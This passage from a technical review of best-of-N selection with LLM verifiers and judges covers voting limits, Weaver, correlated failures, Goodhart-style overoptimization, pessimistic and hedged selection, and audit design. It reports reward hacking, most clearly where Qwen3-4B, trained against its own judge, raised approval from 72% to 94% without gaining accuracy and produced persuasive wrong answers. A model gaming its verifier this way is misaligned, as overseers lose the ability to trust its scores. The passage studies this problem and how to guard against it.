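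Zhou also proves that changing the voting rule can't solve the problem if every judge relies on how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, so is any rule in which an extra vote in favor never counts against an answer, such as majority or unanimity. These rules will accept wrong answers that look plausible enough to convince every judge.

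Running a program or having the judge solve the problem before it uses the candidate can get around this limit, because these checks add a different kind of evidence. This evidence may be needed only when the judges are nearly split. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that the effective number of judges is an average over all items, so it may not reflect the benefit of a check that helps mainly in close votes. One earlier system called a symbolic logic solver only when its five models split three to two.

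### A case where many weak verifiers worked

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result in favor of combining verifiers. Its system, Weaver, combined 33 open reward models and judges to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

Weaver gives more weight to verifiers it estimates to be more accurate, and it needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. It converts each score to a yes or no, discards the least useful verifiers, and measures how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same answers. If the verifiers' errors are independent given whether an answer is correct, this rate depends only on the two verifiers' true and false positive rates and the share of answers that are correct. With many pairs, Weaver can solve for each verifier's accuracy, then calculate how likely each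 answer is to be correct.

The table also gives the accuracy of returning the most common of the 100 answers, which needs no verifier.

| Benchmark | First answer | Most common answer | Weaver | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
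| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

Weaver captured about three-quarters of the possible gain on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, and more than nine-tenths on the other two. The weights were important, since simply averaging ten reward models that ranked highly on a public leaderboard gave 69.1%, hardly better than taking the first answer.

Kohli, by contrast, found that weighting judges by accuracy gained at most 0.2 points, probably because the nine judges were similarly accurate, at 64% to 72%, so there was little to gain from trusting some more than others. The success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points.

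Weaver's assumption that verifiers err independently is also a weakness. Weaver infers accuracy from agreement, so verifiers that make the same mistakes can look more accurate than they are. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that combining up to fifteen verifiers improved on the best single one by as much as 8.5 points, but the gains shrank as they added more. They attribute this to biases the verifiers share on hard questions.

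Weaver also did much worse in another GPQA test, in which Iyengar used its published scores to choose among answers from the older Llama 3.1 70B on a larger set of 646 questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, while selection with a single judge verdict reached 46% to 49%. On MATH-500, picking the highest-scoring answer reached 86% to 93%, compared with 81% for the judges. This GPQA test used a different question set and a different generator from the original, so it isn't clear which change caused the drop.

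### Why the same generator keeps failing

Even a perfect verifier can't help on a task where every candidate is wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH is 61% at ten tries, rather than the 96% expected from its average accuracy of 27%, mainly because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

A rough calculation shows how much those 44 matter. If the model never solved them, it would have to solve the other 84 about 41% of the time to average 27%. Ten tries would then succeed on nearly all of the 84 and none of the 44, so coverage would be 65%. Differences in difficulty among the 84 can account for most of the remaining drop from 65% to 61%.

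In Iyengar's data, 10,000 draws per problem produce at least one correct answer for 98% of the hard problems. But the accuracy of returning the most common answer stays near 43%, and an ordinary verifier would not help much on the hardest problems. If one answer in a thousand is correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, less than half a percent of the answers it accepts are correct.

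### When a second generator helps

A second generator helps most on tasks where every draw from the first fails. Suppose generator A succeeds 50% of the time on half the tasks and 5% on the rest. Generator B succeeds 30% of the time on one half and 5% on the other. The table compares drawing only from A with drawing equally from both. The last column shows the results of picking at random among the candidates accepted by the lenient verifier from the earlier examples (true positive rate 0.9, false positive rate 0.2).

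| Source of candidates | Coverage with ten draws | Success with the lenient verifier and many draws |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| A and B, with B better on the tasks A is good at | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| A and B, with B better on the tasks A usually fails | 0.92 | 0.56 |

B has the same average accuracy in both mixtures. Its draws add 22 points of coverage if B is good at the problems A fails, but none if it shares A's weaknesses. With the lenient verifier, the benefit is much smaller because B also contributes wrong answers that pass, and the mixture does worse than A alone if B shares A's weaknesses.

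For a perfect verifier, Iyengar proves exactly when giving some of A's N draws to B can raise coverage:

E[(1 − p_A)^N × log(1 − p_B)] < E[(1 − p_A)^N × log(1 − p_A)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two generators' chances of solving a task, and E is the average over tasks. The factor (1 − p_A)^N is the chance that A fails on all N draws, so tasks that A solves easily get almost no weight. B can therefore help even if it is much less accurate than A overall. If the two generators' success rates have the same distribution over tasks, an even mixture never has lower coverage than either alone.

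Real generators tend to have the same weaknesses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B each solve 38 of the 128 MATH problems less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two would have gained 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6. Iyengar's model, which allows for the correlation, predicted 2.4. Across the pairs of generators in the study, assuming independence overstated the gain by up to about 7 points.

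The same pattern appears among software agents, even when they are many and varied. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not resolved by any of the 175 submitted systems that Iyengar examined, and 67 were resolved by fewer than 5% of those systems.

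## Can choosing among more candidates make the result worse?

Choosing among more candidates can make the result worse if the verifier gives its highest scores to bad candidates. Drawing more candidates raises the winning score, but the winner's quality can keep rising, level off, or rise for a while and then fall. In the normal model, average quality is a linear function of the score, so selection either helps at every N or hurts at every N. With other distributions, average quality can level off or fall at the highest scores, which is where the winners come from when N is large.

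Researchers call the decline reward hacking, overoptimization or Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

### How often very large errors occur

Suppose half of the candidates are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The score is quality plus an error that doesn't depend on quality. A good candidate scores above t if its error exceeds t − 1, and a bad one if its error exceeds t. Among candidates that score above t, the odds of a good one are therefore

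P(error > t − 1) / P(error > t)

The table gives the share of good candidates for three kinds of error: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential with P(error > x) = e^(−x), and power-law with P(error > x) = 1/(1 + x)³. The winning score rises with N, so rows further down the table correspond to drawing more candidates.

| Score above | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
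| 1 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

A bad candidate needs one more point of error than a good one to reach the same score. With normal errors, the larger error becomes less likely relative to the smaller one as scores rise, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. With exponential errors, the larger error is less likely by the same factor at every score above 1, so all those scores are equally strong evidence of quality. With power-law errors, an error of 101 is almost as likely as one of 100, so an extremely high score provides almost no evidence of quality.

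Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of the normal and power-law results. They model stronger selection as a rising cutoff score. If the error is independent of quality and has thin enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, average quality above the cutoff rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential, and quality has sufficiently thinner tails, average quality returns to that of a random draw, and the user gains nothing from the extra computation.

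El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when errors are exponentially distributed, the selected candidate's quality levels off as the number of candidates grows. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formula gives a plateau of 0.77 when the errors average 0.25 and 0.90 when they average 0.1.

They also measure the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring candidates, but this correlation can be misleading. In the earlier example with normal errors and a within-task correlation of 0.45, the correlation among the top 1% of scores is only 0.15, mainly because those scores are all similar. But those candidates are 1.19 standard deviations better than average, and a higher cutoff would select better ones.

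The errors of real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 replies from a Llama model, and the scores roughly followed a normal curve. This suggests that its errors have thin tails, so independent heavy-tailed errors probably don't explain the declines that researchers have observed with other reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the declines more likely happen because errors depend on quality.

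### When the largest errors go to bad candidates

Even a verifier whose errors average zero at every level of quality can fail this way. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal scoring error with variance 4, and the verifier scores all others exactly. The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0 as scores increase, but the limit is 1. At very high scores, nearly all candidates come from the noisy group, because a large error is far more likely than an equally extreme quality. Within that group, candidates with quality near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score, so they make up nearly all of the highest-scoring candidates.

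In this example, the dependence caps the gain but doesn't remove it. A small change makes selection harmful: if only candidates with a quality between −2 and −1 get noisy scores, the same reasoning gives a limit of −1, one standard deviation worse than a random draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that quality can fall without limit even when the errors have the same mean and variance at every level of quality. This happens because the worst candidates have the heaviest error tails.

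Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases without assuming independence. When quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, average quality above a high cutoff m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This keeps rising with m whenever quality varies more than the error does. Under the same condition, the gain in the normal model can't be negative.

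In the other case, quality follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and worse candidates tend to get larger errors. The overall error has a power-law tail with exponent b. Among candidates above a cutoff m, measured in units of the smallest possible error, average quality is about 1/m^(b−1). With b = 3 and a cutoff of 10, it is 0.01, a hundredth of the average for a random draw. With b = 5 it falls to 0.0001, even though the error's tail is thinner. The thickness of the tail therefore doesn't determine the outcome on its own when errors depend on quality.

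### A rare flaw with a very high score

Suppose a generator writes four kinds of summary, and the verifier scores three of them exactly right. Summaries of the fourth kind contain an invented quotation, which makes them nearly worthless but leads the verifier to give them the highest score.

| Kind of summary | Share of draws | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Good | 39% | 70 | 70 |
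| Excellent | 10% | 90 | 90 |
| Invented quotation | 1% | 10 | 95 |

A flawed summary wins whenever at least one appears, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. An excellent one wins if there are no flawed summaries and at least one excellent one, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.89^N. Working down the list in the same way gives

average quality = 10 + 80 × 0.99^N − 20 × 0.89^N − 20 × 0.5^N

| N | Chance that a flawed summary wins | Average quality |
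|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 61.4 |
| 4 | 4% | 73.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 76.1 |
| 16 | 15% | 75.0 |
| 32 | 28% | 67.5 |
| 64 | 47% | 52.0 |
| 256 | 92% | 16.1 |

Quality peaks at N = 10, and from N = 44 on, best-of-N does worse than a random draw. Yet the within-task correlation between score and quality is 0.82, higher than for any of Landesberg's five judges. With that correlation, the normal model would predict a quality of about 89 at N = 64, but the actual quality is 52.

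If the flaw were ten times rarer, the best N would be about 31, with a quality of 87. The user can draw more candidates before quality falls when the flaw is rarer, but a rarer flaw is also harder to find in testing. A user who tested only up to N = 8 would see quality rise at every step in both cases.

### A judge that prefers the wrong answer

Quality can also peak and then fall without any rare flaw, if the answer the judge scores highest lies beyond the right one. Suppose a generator's numerical estimates average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the true value is 1, and the judge gives higher scores to estimates closer to 3. As N grows, the selected estimate moves on average from 0 toward 3, passing the true value. The average squared error is 2.0 with one draw, 0.5 with four and 0.9 with sixteen, and it eventually approaches 4.

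Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyze a model of this kind with a softer selection rule than best-of-N. The rule picks a candidate at random but favors high scores, and a number called the temperature sets how strongly. At a temperature of zero it always takes the top score, and at a very high temperature it ignores the scores. For fairly high temperatures, they derive a finite best N when the judge's preferred answer is far enough from the generator's average answer. When the judge's preference is close to the truth, more candidates always help.

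They found the same pattern, with the lowest error at a finite number of candidates, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and Mistral-7B judged the answers. With a much better verifier, a reward model trained to check each step, the error fell slowly and almost steadily as N grew. In Halder and Pehlevan's fit, the error was proportional to N^(−0.187) for Llama-3-8B and N^(−0.063) for a small DeepSeek model. On those curves, halving the error would take about 41 times as many candidates for Llama and about 60,000 times as many for the DeepSeek model.

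### Does quality fall in practice?

The best-known experiments are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used one reward model as the measure of true quality and trained other reward models to imitate its preferences. As they optimized harder against an imitation, the first model's score rose and then fell. Using a reward model as the measure of quality makes it easy to score huge numbers of candidates, but its scores may differ from their actual quality.

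*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) used the same design with 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Its imitations had only 44 million parameters, and some learned from preferences with 25% of the labels wrong. In some runs true quality rose and then fell, while in others the imitation's scores matched the true scores so poorly that any selection lowered quality.

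GSM8K provides a more direct test because each problem has a known answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) used an open reward model, OASST, to select answers from several generators. As N grew, accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though the selected answers' reward scores kept rising.

In Zhou's experiment with programs by Qwen3-1.7B, quality leveled off instead. As the number of candidates rose from one to sixteen, the judge went from accepting about 47% of the kept programs to accepting 88%, but the share that passed the hidden tests barely changed. A user who saw only the judge's verdicts would have inferred a large improvement when there was almost none. Zhou also had Ministral-3-8B choose among sixteen of its own answers on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its acceptance rate for the chosen answers was 35 percentage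 points higher than their accuracy.

Most of these experiments used weak verifiers, so they show that the decline can happen but not how large N must be for it to happen with a strong verifier.

### Answers that pass only after many attempts

In the human check in *Mining or Synthesis?*, answers that had passed only after more attempts were wrong more often. The table gives the shares of wrong answers, along with the verdicts of two language models.

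| Attempts needed | Wrong, by human experts | Wrong, by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Wrong, by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

The two language models marked far fewer of the accepted answers wrong than the experts did, so using them as a second check would have missed many of the errors.

The share of wrong answers rises in these figures because the problems that need many attempts are mostly hard ones, as with the programs that Stroebl and colleagues studied. An answer that passes after many failed attempts is therefore less trustworthy than one that passes early. The figures don't show that a larger N makes the accepted answers to a given problem worse.

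### Selection rules that avoid the decline

The simplest remedy is a smaller N. In the summarization example, N = 10 is best, but finding that out requires ratings of true quality. The best N can also differ between tasks.

Huang and colleagues prove that the amount by which best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy is bounded by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good candidate. The second is √N × ε, where ε² is the verifier's average squared error on the generator's outputs. This term arises because best-of-N returns any given output at most N times as often as the generator produces it, so the average squared error among winners is at most Nε². Balancing the two terms gives a best N proportional to about ε^(−2/3), so reducing ε to an eighth allows about four times as many candidates. The bound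 is for the worst case, and a particular verifier may allow a much larger N.

**Random choice above a threshold.** The user picks at random among the candidates that score above a fixed threshold. In the example, with a threshold of 90, ten out of eleven accepted summaries are excellent and one is flawed, so the average quality is 83. Drawing more candidates doesn't change that average. The rule relies on good candidates outnumbering flawed ones above the threshold. With a threshold of 95, only flawed summaries pass, and the average quality is 10.

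**Pessimistic selection.** Huang and colleagues propose a rule that favors high scores but limits how much it favors them:

1. Draw N candidates and use their scores to set a cutoff.
2. Give each candidate a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and zero if it scores below.
3. Draw new candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, until one is accepted.

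With a cutoff of 70 in the example, a flawed summary gets a weight of 25 and an excellent one gets 20. Since excellent summaries are ten times as common, the rule returns an excellent summary 89% of the time, and average quality is 81. However large N is, the rule returns flawed summaries 11 times as often as the generator writes them, while best-of-64 returns them 47 times as often.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with the right setting for this rule, no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee for the same ε. That setting depends on ε and on how likely the generator is to write good answers, which users rarely know. On GSM8K, the rule's accuracy stayed roughly level at values of N where best-of-N's accuracy fell.

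**Hedging.** Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of candidates with known quality to find where the peak is. Rank candidates by score from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and let q(u) be the average quality at rank u. The highest of N random ranks has density Nu^(N−1), so

average quality = ∫₀¹ q(u) N u^(N−1) du

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the peak:

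∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically and can also tune the temperature of soft best-of-N, which picks candidates at random but favors those with high scores. In a simulation with 60,000 replies to one prompt, the scores were accurate except among the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection at the best temperature gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N.

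HedgeTune needs enough rated candidates near the top of the ranking to reveal rare flaws. It also assumes that average quality has only one peak as N grows. Average quality can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one. Suppose quality is 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.7 and above 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. Average quality is then 0.21 at N = 1, 0.26 at N = 2, 0.12 at N = 10 and 0.18 at N = 20, and it keeps rising after that. Their claim does hold when quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it.

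The table compares these rules on the summaries, using the best setting for each rule. The figures for the last three rules assume a very large number of draws.

| Rule | Setting | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 10 | 76 |
| Random choice above a threshold | Score of 90 or more | 83 |
| Pessimistic selection | Cutoff of 70 | 81 |
| Soft best-of-N | Temperature of 8 | 75 |

A different flaw could change the order, and choosing these settings required knowing the true quality. Any of the four returns mostly flawed summaries if set too aggressively.

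For tasks with short final answers, *Majority of the Bests* repeatedly resamples from the candidates already drawn, picks the highest-scoring candidate in each resample, and returns the answer picked most often. Suppose best-of-N would return the right answer 45% of the time and three wrong answers 25%, 20% and 10% of the time. With enough candidates, the answer picked most often is right almost every time. The method beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and reward model. It depends on the right answer being best-of-N's most likely pick. If a shared error made best-of-N return one wrong answer 55% of the time, the method would likewise return that answer almost every time.

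### Training the generator against the verifier

Best-of-16 can return a given flaw at most sixteen times as often as the generator produces it. Training the generator to score higher with the verifier has no such limit, because training can change how often the generator produces the flaw.

Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On the test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same training method, raised accuracy by about three points and left the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy unchanged.

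This training produced the persuasive wrong answers that Zhou's panel of three judges often accepted. On 255 problems, all three judges accepted a wrong answer only after the training, and on 117 of those, none of them had accepted the model's earlier answer.

The problem is smaller when the generator is usually right, because approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When Qwen3-4B could reason before answering and was right 84% of the time, approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 points after training. The outcome also varies by chance. Approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five training runs with Gemma-3-12B.

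Having the judge answer first prevented the problem in these experiments. The judge then accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. Even with this reliable reward, the generator's accuracy didn't improve much.

Some methods train the generator on examples selected by best-of-N, which can also teach it the verifier's mistakes. *Mining or Synthesis?* replaced the correct answer with 0 for 20% of the training problems. With sixteen candidates per problem, Llama-3.1-8B found an answer that matched the false label 28% of the time, versus 4% with two. After four rounds of training, however, it was more accurate with sixteen candidates (19.1%) than with two (12.7%), because two yielded too few useful examples. With correct labels, going from two candidates to sixteen lowered its final accuracy slightly, from 21.7% to 20.7%.

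A common safeguard is to penalize the generator for moving away from its original behavior. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so the average score is 1.5. If the generator raises the probability of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand, its average score doubles to 3, but the KL divergence is only 0.013. If the high scores are due to error, quality doesn't improve.

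*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which grows much faster when rare outputs become common. For the same change, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 6.9. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits how far training can raise the score, for a class of heavy tails that doesn't include power laws.

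## How can one tell beforehand whether selection will help?

The most reliable way to tell is to run a small labeled trial on the user's own tasks, with the generator and verifier they plan to use. Published error rates are a poor substitute because a verifier's errors depend on which generator's mistakes it is checking.

1. Collect tasks like those the system will face, and draw candidates for each from the generator to be used. Iyengar's trials typically had 8 to 64 candidates per task.
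2. Score every candidate with the verifier. Record ties and unusable outputs too.
3. Label a sample of candidates by a method independent of the verifier, such as a known answer, a much larger test suite or an expert's assessment. Include the top-scoring candidates.
4. Estimate the true and false positive rates for each task separately.
5. Calculate the average quality of the kept candidate at the intended N, and subtract the average quality of a random one.
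6. Repeat the audit when the generator, the verifier or the kind of task changes.

If all n candidates for a task have labels, step 5 needs no model. With no ties, the candidate with the i-th lowest score wins in C(i − 1, N − 1) of the C(n, N) possible sets of N. The accuracy is the sum of these shares over the correct candidates. For the ten answers to the triangle task, it is 0.40 at N = 1, 0.56 at N = 3, 0.53 at N = 4 and zero at N = 10. The last figure depends entirely on the highest-scoring answer, which is wrong, so a reliable estimate needs many tasks, or many more candidates than N.

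Landesberg tested how many labeled prompts it takes to estimate the share of the possible gain that a judge recovers. The 95% interval was 19% to 23% with labels for all 5,000 chat prompts, and 17% to 29% with labels for a random tenth of them. Concentrating the labels on prompts where the top two scores were close gave a less precise estimate than choosing prompts at random.

### How many winners to label

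A random sample of candidates may contain few like those that best-of-N selects. In the earlier summarization example, 1% of summaries contain an invented quotation, and the verifier scores those highest. A random sample of 100 summaries has a 37% chance of including none of them. Of 100 summaries selected by best-of-N at N = 64, about 47 would contain an invented quotation.

A smooth curve fitted to ordinary scores can't replace labels for the highest-scoring answers. Iyengar's forecast of best-of-16 accuracy on SWE-bench Verified was 2.4 percentage points too high when it used the measured distribution of scores, and 7.4 points too low when it used a normal curve instead.

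The user also needs labels for other candidates, to measure the generator's accuracy without selection and to find correct candidates that the verifier rejects. One option is to label every winner and a random 10% of the rest, then count each candidate from that 10% ten times in any average over all candidates.

Suppose the generator is known to be right 60% of the time, and the user wants to know whether the winners are right 70% of the time. With n labeled winners and a true precision of P, the measured precision has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n). The table shows where 95% of measurements would fall.

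| Labeled winners | If true precision is 60% | If true precision is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46–74% | 57–83% |
| 100 | 50–70% | 61–79% |
| 200 | 53–67% | 64–76% |
| 350 | 55–65% | 65–75% |

The two ranges stop overlapping at about 350 winners. About 180 are enough for a conventional test that would detect a true precision of 70% four times in five and raise a false alarm one time in twenty. If the user also has to estimate the 60% from a separate random sample, the same test requires about 360 winners and 360 random candidates. Comparing each winner with a random candidate for the same task can reduce the sample required. If exactly one of the two is correct on 30% of tasks, about 230 tasks are enough.

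These figures assume that each winner comes from a different task. If the user labels ten winners from each of 20 tasks, and correctness within a task has a correlation of 0.5, the 200 labels give only as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36, independent ones.

Stopping a test as soon as the result looks decisive also causes errors. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every item, up to 3,000 items. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 54% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%, but were wider. Fixing the sample size in advance is simpler.

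### Why pooled error rates mislead

Error rates pooled over all tasks can predict a gain that doesn't exist. Suppose the generator is right 80% of the time on the easy half of the tasks and 20% on the hard half. A judge accepts 80% of answers to easy tasks and 20% of answers to hard ones, whether they are right or wrong, so selecting with it gains nothing.

But most right answers are to easy tasks and most wrong ones are to hard tasks, so the judge's pooled true positive rate is 0.68 and its pooled false positive rate is 0.32. If the user applies these rates to both the easy and the hard half, the accept-or-reject formula predicts that drawing many answers will raise average accuracy from 50% to 62%.

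Iyengar found a similar error on GPQA's science questions when forecasting how much it would help to follow the majority of nine judge verdicts on each candidate instead of just one. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of questions with a correct final choice.

| Candidates per question | Actual gain | Predicted from each question's own rates | Predicted from pooled rates |
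|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 10.0 |

The pooled forecast was about twice as high as it should have been at N = 64 because the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. Differences between subjects can cause the same problem. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that a judge's scores can look well calibrated overall even when they are too high in one subject and too low in another.

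Rates for single tasks are harder to estimate. If the generator is right 10% of the time, eight candidates contain fewer than one correct answer on average, which is too few to measure a true positive rate. Iyengar addresses this by shrinking each task's rates toward the average, more strongly when the task has few labels.

Even so, pooled rates gave slightly better forecasts on CodeContests, with an average error of 2.1 points compared with 2.6 for task-specific rates. On SWE-bench Verified, task-specific rates were much better, with an error of 2.7 points compared with 5.4. The user can fit both versions to half of the trial data and keep the one that better predicts the result on the full data.

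### The SPLIT planner

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, published in October 2026, uses such a trial to choose which generators to use, how many candidates to draw, how many verdicts to collect and how strict the verifier should be. Its inputs are the labeled candidates with their verifier scores or verdicts, the cost of each candidate and verdict, and a budget per task. It estimates from the trial how difficulty varies between tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how often repeated verdicts make the same mistake. It then calculates the expected success of each combination of settings that fits the budget and returns the best.

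Iyengar tested SPLIT on existing data from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and software repair, with 26 models and six kinds of real verifier. The planner used half of the tasks, usually with 32 candidates each, and Iyengar scored its choice on the other half by regret, the number of percentage points by which a choice falls short of the best option in hindsight. In every setting, some version of SPLIT had a regret of about 0.8 points or less, and the lowest was 0.02. Every fixed rule had a regret of at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model had a regret of 12.4 points on MATH, mainly because the smallest budgets were too small for even one of its answers.

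Treating errors as independent raised SPLIT's regret from 0.54 to 1.69 points on MATH, where the verifier was simulated. On GPQA, where the judges were real, treating a candidate's repeated verdicts as independent raised it from 0.11 to 0.53.

SPLIT's forecasts can be inaccurate even when its regret is low. On MATH, the largest forecasting error among the options averaged 11 points, but this did little harm because most of the error was common to all options and left their order unchanged. SPLIT is therefore better at choosing between options than at predicting the size of the gain, so a user who wants to know whether to select at all should include "no verifier" as an option.

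On SWE-bench Verified, not using the verifier was the best option at N = 1, where filtering cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. SPLIT chose that option at N = 1, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter threshold for four or more. Its average regret was 0.33 points, compared with 2.62 for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for never using the verifier. With pooled error rates, its regret was 2.36, little better than the fixed threshold.

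SPLIT treats the candidates for a task as independent draws, so near-duplicate answers could make its forecasts wrong, especially at large N.

### When the generator changes

A verifier's error rates measured on one generator can be badly wrong for another. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of one generator's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. On a new generator that is right 30% of the time, the verifier still accepts 90% of the right answers but now accepts 40% of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts 55% of all the new answers.

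A standard way to estimate a generator's accuracy from a judge's verdicts, described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), is

accuracy = (acceptance rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

With the old rates, this gives an estimated accuracy of (0.55 − 0.20)/0.70, or 50%, and an expected precision of 82%. The true values are 30% and 49%.

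Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives each judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate.

| Judge | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B | Answers by Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.18 |

Mistral Large was clearly useful on Qwen's answers but possibly no better than chance on Gemma's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both generators, the corrected scores put Gemma 22 to 33 points behind Qwen, although Gemma was 5 points ahead.

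Such differences arise partly because generators make different kinds of mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak generators often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to spot. Strong ones may miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake, so the wrong answer looks sound.

Output length may also matter. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. This is a reason to repeat the audit when a new agent takes more steps, although the analysis doesn't establish that length caused the drop.

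### When another model supplies the labels

Labels are expensive, so users often treat a stronger model's scores as the truth. This can make judges look worse or better than they are, depending on how the stronger model's errors relate to theirs.

Suppose a judge gives a candidate the score q + e, where q is the candidate's quality and e is the judge's error. The reference model scores it q + u, where u is the reference's own error. The judge's measured error is therefore e − u. If u is independent of e, the measured error has variance Var(e) + Var(u), so the judge looks noisier than it is. When the user compares several judges with the same reference, the same u enters all their measured errors and looks like an error the judges share.

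A second reference, with error v, can remove this effect. The user measures the judge's error against each reference and takes the covariance of the two results:

Cov(e − u, e − v) = Var(e) − Cov(e, u) − Cov(e, v) + Cov(u, v)

If the three errors are independent, the last three terms are zero and only the judge's own error variance remains. The same calculation works for a panel's average score. Afrin and Shihab simulated four judges whose averaged error had a true variance of 0.625, and added noise to the references.

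| Noise variance of each reference | Estimate with one reference | Estimate with two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.62 |

With a noise variance of 1, a user with one reference would conclude that the four judges were worth 1.2 independent ones, when they were really worth 1.6.

The correction fails when the errors aren't independent. The estimate is too high if the two references share errors with each other, and too low if they share errors with the judge. In the extreme case where the judge and both references overrate the same answers by ten points, the measured error is zero. The generator is an especially poor reference because models are more likely to accept their own wrong answers, as Jin and colleagues found.

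Choosing references from different model families doesn't guarantee independence. Kohli's simulation of independent judges accounted for question difficulty and still predicted much higher accuracy than the real panel achieved. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why those judges failed together. Pairing a language model with an exact answer checker is safer than pairing two language models, because the checker and the model work in different ways.

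Two references may not measure the same thing. Afrin and Shihab found that scores from reward models in the Llama and Mistral families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both had measured quality well, the second correlation would also have been positive.

The correction also needs a lot of data. With 80 pairs of real mathematics answers, Afrin and Shihab could not derive a useful upper limit on the judges' error. They estimate that a tight limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

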